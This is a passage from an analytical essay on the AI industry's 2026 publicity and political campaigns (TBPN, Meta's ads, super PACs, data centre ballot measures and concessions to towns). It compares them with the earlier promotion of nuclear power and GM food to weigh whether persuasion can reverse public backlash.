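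TBPN is a daily programme popular with people who work in technology, so even flattering coverage would hardly reach critics such as the graduates who booed or the residents who fill council meetings. OpenAI bought it for a price the Financial Times put in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI (2026) promised the hosts editorial independence but also said they would help with the company's marketing. They now report to Chris Lehane, who has blamed "doomers" for the backlash. Altman said he didn't expect the show to go any easier on OpenAI (Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026)).

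Meta aimed at a wider audience. Its commercial, part of a larger publicity effort, promised that the "future is for everyone", according to Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026). Zuckerberg also published a 6,500-word essay on the good AI could do, which Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, dismisses as an attempt to win over the public. The commercial hardly mentioned AI's benefits, so it was a poor test of whether explaining them persuades people. Engadget's *Meta's pro-AI ad campaign is conspicuously light on AI* describes footage of crowds, smiles and a dancing couple.

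Rob Walker, who writes about branding, thinks the industry could do much better. In Fast Company's *AI’s got a brand problem. The CEOs aren’t helping*, he advises it to talk about early cancer detection and the protein research that won a Nobel Prize. He says Apple and Google "led with wonder, not worry". But people who bought an iPhone could judge it for themselves, while most people will never see an AI predict the shape of a protein. Participants in Engagious's focus groups believed few promises about what AI would do. They might have believed an account of what it had already done, which is closer to Walker's proposal.

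OpenAI took a group of online creators to cabins in the Hudson Valley for beekeeping, farm dinners and lessons in its new work software. Andrew Yeung, a commentator quoted in *OpenAI wanted a feel-good influencer trip. It created a ‘comms disaster’ instead* (Sataua, 2026), thought the company should have spent the money on teaching the wider public about AI. OpenAI replied that the creators were there to practise with its tools and that such events are standard in the technology industry. Two videos criticising the trip drew more than 500,000 views between them, while the guests' own posts drew a few thousand at most, according to DesignRush. Nobody polled the viewers, so we don't know how the trip affected their opinion of OpenAI.

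Build American AI, a group backed by investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tried to shift attention to China. A marketing agency working for the group offered influencers money to present Chinese progress in AI as a threat to Americans, according to a WIRED article quoted by Tech Oversight. The group then turned to data centres. In *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads*, Wilkins (2026) doubts that its advertisements can work, citing Annenberg's finding that most Americans oppose a data centre nearby. But Annenberg finished its survey before the advertisements began, so the survey can't show whether they worked.

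The same problem affects most attempts to judge the campaigns. Between Annenberg's surveys of early spring and summer, the share of Americans who expected AI to harm the country barely changed. OpenAI bought TBPN in that interval, but Meta's commercial, the retreat and the data centre advertisements came later. Layoffs, electricity bills and news about hacking could have affected opinion too. To isolate the effect of an advertisement, a researcher would compare places:

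effect = change in opinion where it ran − change in opinion where it did not

Suppose opposition to data centres rose from 55% to 60% in counties that saw the advertisements and from 55% to 65% in similar counties that didn't. The advertisements would have kept opposition 5 points lower than it would otherwise have been. Rising opposition in 2026 therefore means that any benefit from the publicity was too small to reverse the trend, but it doesn't prove that the publicity was useless.

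### The November elections

Election results, at least, are public. Most of the industry's political money passed through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The biggest network, Leading the Future, favors light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run an investment firm, gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife are also among its largest donors. Anthropic backs a rival network, Public First, which favors stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

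Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, which was their largest bet on a competitive race. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. In a New York primary in June, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had helped write an AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bores thinks the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

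A super PAC can still claim a high success rate by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how this worked for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for those in AI. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones:

(74 + 10) / (74 + 18) ≈ 91%

In the competitive races alone, its success rate was 56%. The AI networks mostly avoided such races in the autumn. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, and takes this as a sign that the networks knew how unpopular AI had become. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

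However, the losses are weak evidence about publicity for AI. Super PACs can fill their advertisements with other subjects, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress that night. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If voters had been punishing candidates for wanting light regulation, Public First's Republicans should have done better than Leading the Future's. A national swing towards the Democrats explains both groups' losses more simply.

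Local ballot measures provide a cleaner test because voters were deciding about data centres, not parties. Voters went against data centres in 40 of 41 measures across ten states (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra checks on industrial projects. All 21 votes in Ohio went against data centres, two months after Build American AI began advertising there. Some of these places may already have been hostile, since opponents are most likely to force a vote where they expect to win. But a Bowling Green State University poll found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban, so hostility in Ohio extended beyond the towns that voted.

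### Concessions to towns and workers

Companies also changed their conduct, not just their presentation, by offering people something in return for accepting AI. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to subsidise electricity rates and limit its water use in places where it builds data centres. Others offered job guarantees and investment in clean water, according to *ШІ не може завоювати прихильність людей* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that cites The Wall Street Journal. In one Louisiana parish, a Meta data centre led to bonuses of $50,000 for teachers. Platformer reports that the large AI companies are also paying for a $500 million programme that will test wage insurance and other help for workers.

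Nobody seems to have compared opposition in similar towns with and without such offers. A simple comparison could make the offers appear to cause opposition, because companies have the most reason to be generous where opposition is already strong. The November votes don't show whether such offers reduce opposition either, because most of the measures concerned data centres in general, not a particular one that came with guaranteed jobs.

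Surveys suggest that concessions are somewhat more likely to work than advertising. Most of the non-supporters in the National Security Institute's survey said what they would want in return for accepting a local data centre, and voters in the Rainey Center's poll liked companies' electricity pledge better as a law than as a voluntary promise. People may therefore value a concession more when someone can enforce it.

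Offering money can also reduce support. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby, and about 51% said yes. When the interviewers added that the Swiss parliament would compensate every resident, agreement fell to about 25%. They concluded in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) that payment had weakened people's sense of civic duty. Few Americans see hosting a private company's data centre as a civic duty, so payment might reduce support less there, but residents could still see a large payment as a bribe or a sign of danger.

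A concession must also outweigh the costs that people know about. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites research projecting that a tax exemption for data centres will cost Texas $3.3 billion. James Talarico, who won the state's Senate race, promised to end the exemption. A local organiser told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres. A company that pays for a new water main in such a county is returning a small part of what residents believe it has taken. Platformer similarly argues that the whole industry's costs to the public are growing faster than its plans to cover them. For example, the industry's demand for memory chips has helped raise the price of computer software and accessories by 15%.

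### Promises and lobbying

Companies have sometimes supported policies that conflict with their public promises. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund to share the gains from AI with all Americans, along with stronger social safety nets. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* contrasts this with the company's support for an Illinois bill that would shield it from liability for large-scale harm caused by its models. Anthropic opposed the bill. The article adds that Brockman had given millions to a super PAC that opposes state regulation of AI, and that nobody independent checks whether Microsoft keeps its promises to towns.

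Some of these positions are compatible. Leading the Future asks for one national law instead of fifty state laws, and someone can want that and a public wealth fund. The Brockmans are listed as donors in their own names, so their gifts aren't formally OpenAI's policy. Altman said the political money wasn't working, but he didn't say whether such spending was right. The Illinois bill is harder to reconcile with the promise of shared gains, because people harmed by AI might need to sue to get any compensation.

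Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges broke disclosure rules. According to Bot Mutiny, the network did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that none of it went towards elections, while Amodei personally gave the Public First network $1 million. This fits his public calls for regulation better than Brockman's gifts fit OpenAI's proposals, although rules that Anthropic can afford to follow might also burden its smaller competitors.

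Most voters have probably never heard of the Illinois bill, so these cases can't explain much of the backlash directly. They matter more to the journalists, campaigners and officials whom other people rely on to tell them whether a company keeps its word.

### Nuclear power

Governments promoted nuclear power long before most people had seen a reactor. President Eisenhower launched his Atoms for Peace programme at the United Nations in December 1953. The following year Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans' children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1957 Disney broadcast *Our Friend the Atom*, a cheerful film for families.

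The promotion of nuclear power seemed to work for about twenty years, as supporters outnumbered opponents in American polls. This is some of the best evidence for the AI industry leaders who want better marketing. But few people in those years lived near a reactor, and no commercial plant in the United States had had a famous accident, so little contradicted the optimistic message.

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and most later studies found no clear effect on residents' health, but the plant's owner and the authorities gave confused and conflicting accounts of the danger. Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap's *Nuclear Power: Three Decades of Public Opinion* (1994) describes how support for building more reactors turned into majority opposition by the early 1980s. Opposition grew again after the far worse 1986 accident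 at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine.

Public opinion was only one reason the American nuclear industry stalled, and reactors would still have been too expensive if they had been more popular. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, mainly because costs had soared and electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected.

In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic asked 103 students to imagine living near a large nuclear plant and rate how 45 pieces of news would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as a cover-up of a safety problem, reduced trust much more than good news, such as a year without incidents, increased it. Slovic suggested that this was partly because accidents are definite events that people notice, while safety is mostly the absence of events. He also suggested that people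 find bad news more believable, and that once they distrust a company they avoid the contact that might change their minds.

One hypothetical piece of good news did raise the students' trust substantially: a board of local citizens and environmentalists with the legal power to shut the plant down. No slogan on the list gave anyone such control over the managers. If people feel the same about AI, Microsoft could gain more from letting towns enforce its promises than from advertising them.

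Slovic's result has another possible explanation. For *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon asked 396 Britons to rate good and bad news about GM food. Bad news again had more effect overall, but people with firm opinions gave more weight to news that supported their views. Bad news clearly had more influence only among people with moderate opinions. Trust may therefore look fragile partly because so many people already dislike the technology. This explanation makes little practical difference to AI companies, since about half of Americans are mainly concerned about AI and would be inclined to discount good news about it.

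### Genetically modified food

Monsanto, an American company that sold GM seeds, began a £1 million advertising campaign in Britain in June 1998. The advertisements were unusually open and told readers how to contact critics such as Greenpeace. That autumn Monsanto's own pollster, Stanley Greenberg, wrote in a memo that support was collapsing and that the share of Britons with negative feelings about GM ingredients had risen from 38% to 51% in a year. Greenpeace later published the memo. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority later upheld several complaints that Monsanto's claims were misleading. In 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, admitted that the company had antagonised more people than it had persuaded.

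The advertisements may not have caused the fall. Prince Charles attacked GM food in a newspaper that June, and in August a scientist said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, which other scientists disputed. Britons had also learned in 1996 that infected beef could give people a fatal brain disease, after officials had assured them for years that beef was safe. Monsanto's case shows that an expensive and fairly candid campaign can fail to stop a decline, but we can't tell how opinion would have changed without the campaign.

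From 1996 two British supermarket chains sold tomato purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than the same amount of ordinary purée, and it sold well until the controversy over GM food grew. The purée gave shoppers a benefit they could see, whereas Monsanto's soya mainly helped farmers to control weeds and reached shoppers as an ingredient they hadn't chosen.

In 2003 the British government sponsored a national debate, *GM Nation?*, instead of another attempt at persuasion. People held more than 600 meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires, most of them hostile to GM crops. Many of the people who chose to attend were already opponents. A survey of a representative sample found a more divided public, with 36% opposed to GM food, 13% in favour and 39% neither.

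The organisers had expected this problem, so they also recruited 77 people with no previous involvement in the issue, who met twice, two weeks apart, and researched the subject in between. The group became more willing to believe that GM crops might help medicine or poor countries, but their worries about the risks hardened. Seventy-seven people are too few to represent Britain, and some of what they read came from campaigners. Still, two weeks of learning should have reduced their unease if ignorance had been its main cause.

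### What the deficit model leaves out

Promoters of both technologies often relied on the deficit model, which treats opposition as a lack of information. Brian Wynne, a British sociologist, showed the limits of this model in *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), a study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After Chernobyl, rain left radioactive caesium on their hills. The government restricted sales of sheep in June 1986 and said the ban would last about three weeks, but it lasted for years on some farms.

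Government scientists had based their forecast on how caesium behaves in clay. In the acidic, peaty soil of the Cumbrian hills, grass keeps absorbing caesium, so the sheep kept eating it. The scientists also ignored what the farmers knew about where sheep graze and how a hill farm works. The farmers then trusted official statements less, which Wynne argues was a sensible response to experts who had been certain and wrong. People who hear a scientific claim also judge the institution behind it, including whether it admits doubt and whom it serves, and explaining the science again doesn't address those concerns.

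Knowledge does make some difference. Nick Allum and colleagues (2008), in *Science Knowledge and Attitudes across Cultures*, combined 193 surveys from 40 countries. People who knew more science tended to view science more favourably, but the link was weak, with an average correlation below 0.1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other:

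0.1² = 0.01, or 1%

Knowledge therefore accounts for less than 1% of the differences in people's attitudes, and the link was even weaker for some technologies, including GM food. These surveys mostly tested textbook facts, such as whether electrons are smaller than atoms. Facts that bear directly on a person's fear could matter more. A resident worried about water may change her mind if she learns that a planned data centre recirculates nearly all of its water, provided she believes whoever tells her.

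### How AI differs, and fears that faded

Most of the Americans who expect AI to do mainly harm have tried it, whereas few opponents of nuclear power had ever been inside a reactor. This makes the deficit model even less plausible for AI, because there is less ignorance to correct. The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026) quotes Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, who thinks that what technology has done over the last 20 years leads many Americans to expect to lose out from AI.

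Daily use also gives AI companies an advantage that Monsanto never had. If their products become plainly better, hundreds of millions of people will find out without seeing an advertisement, though they will notice failures just as quickly. AI is also harder to avoid than GM food. British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own products when shoppers objected, but a worker can't easily refuse the software her employer has bought. She may therefore take some of her anger into politics, where she can vote against AI in a ballot measure.

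Other technologies have won acceptance after early alarm. Before the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in 1978, critics warned of deformed children and of scientists playing God. The baby, Louise Brown, was healthy, and within weeks a Gallup poll found that about 60% of Americans approved of the procedure. Her birth won the kind of public support that Amodei thinks AI could win only by curing cancer. But IVF did not threaten people's jobs or use their water, so its critics had less to lose from being wrong than AI's critics do.

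These comparisons are biased toward campaigns that failed. People remember nuclear power and GM food because publicity didn't end the controversy, and a campaign that calmed the public early would have left no famous dispute to study. A counterexample to the lesson of these cases would be a technology that became popular through advertising alone, while the product, its risks and its makers' conduct stayed the same. Atoms for Peace comes closest, but its success didn't last after a serious accident.

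Lost support can return, though it may take decades. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who favour nuclear energy rose from 44% in 2016 to 61% in 2025. By then American plants had gone nearly half a century without an accident comparable to Three Mile Island, and many people had come to see reactors as a power source that doesn't warm the climate.
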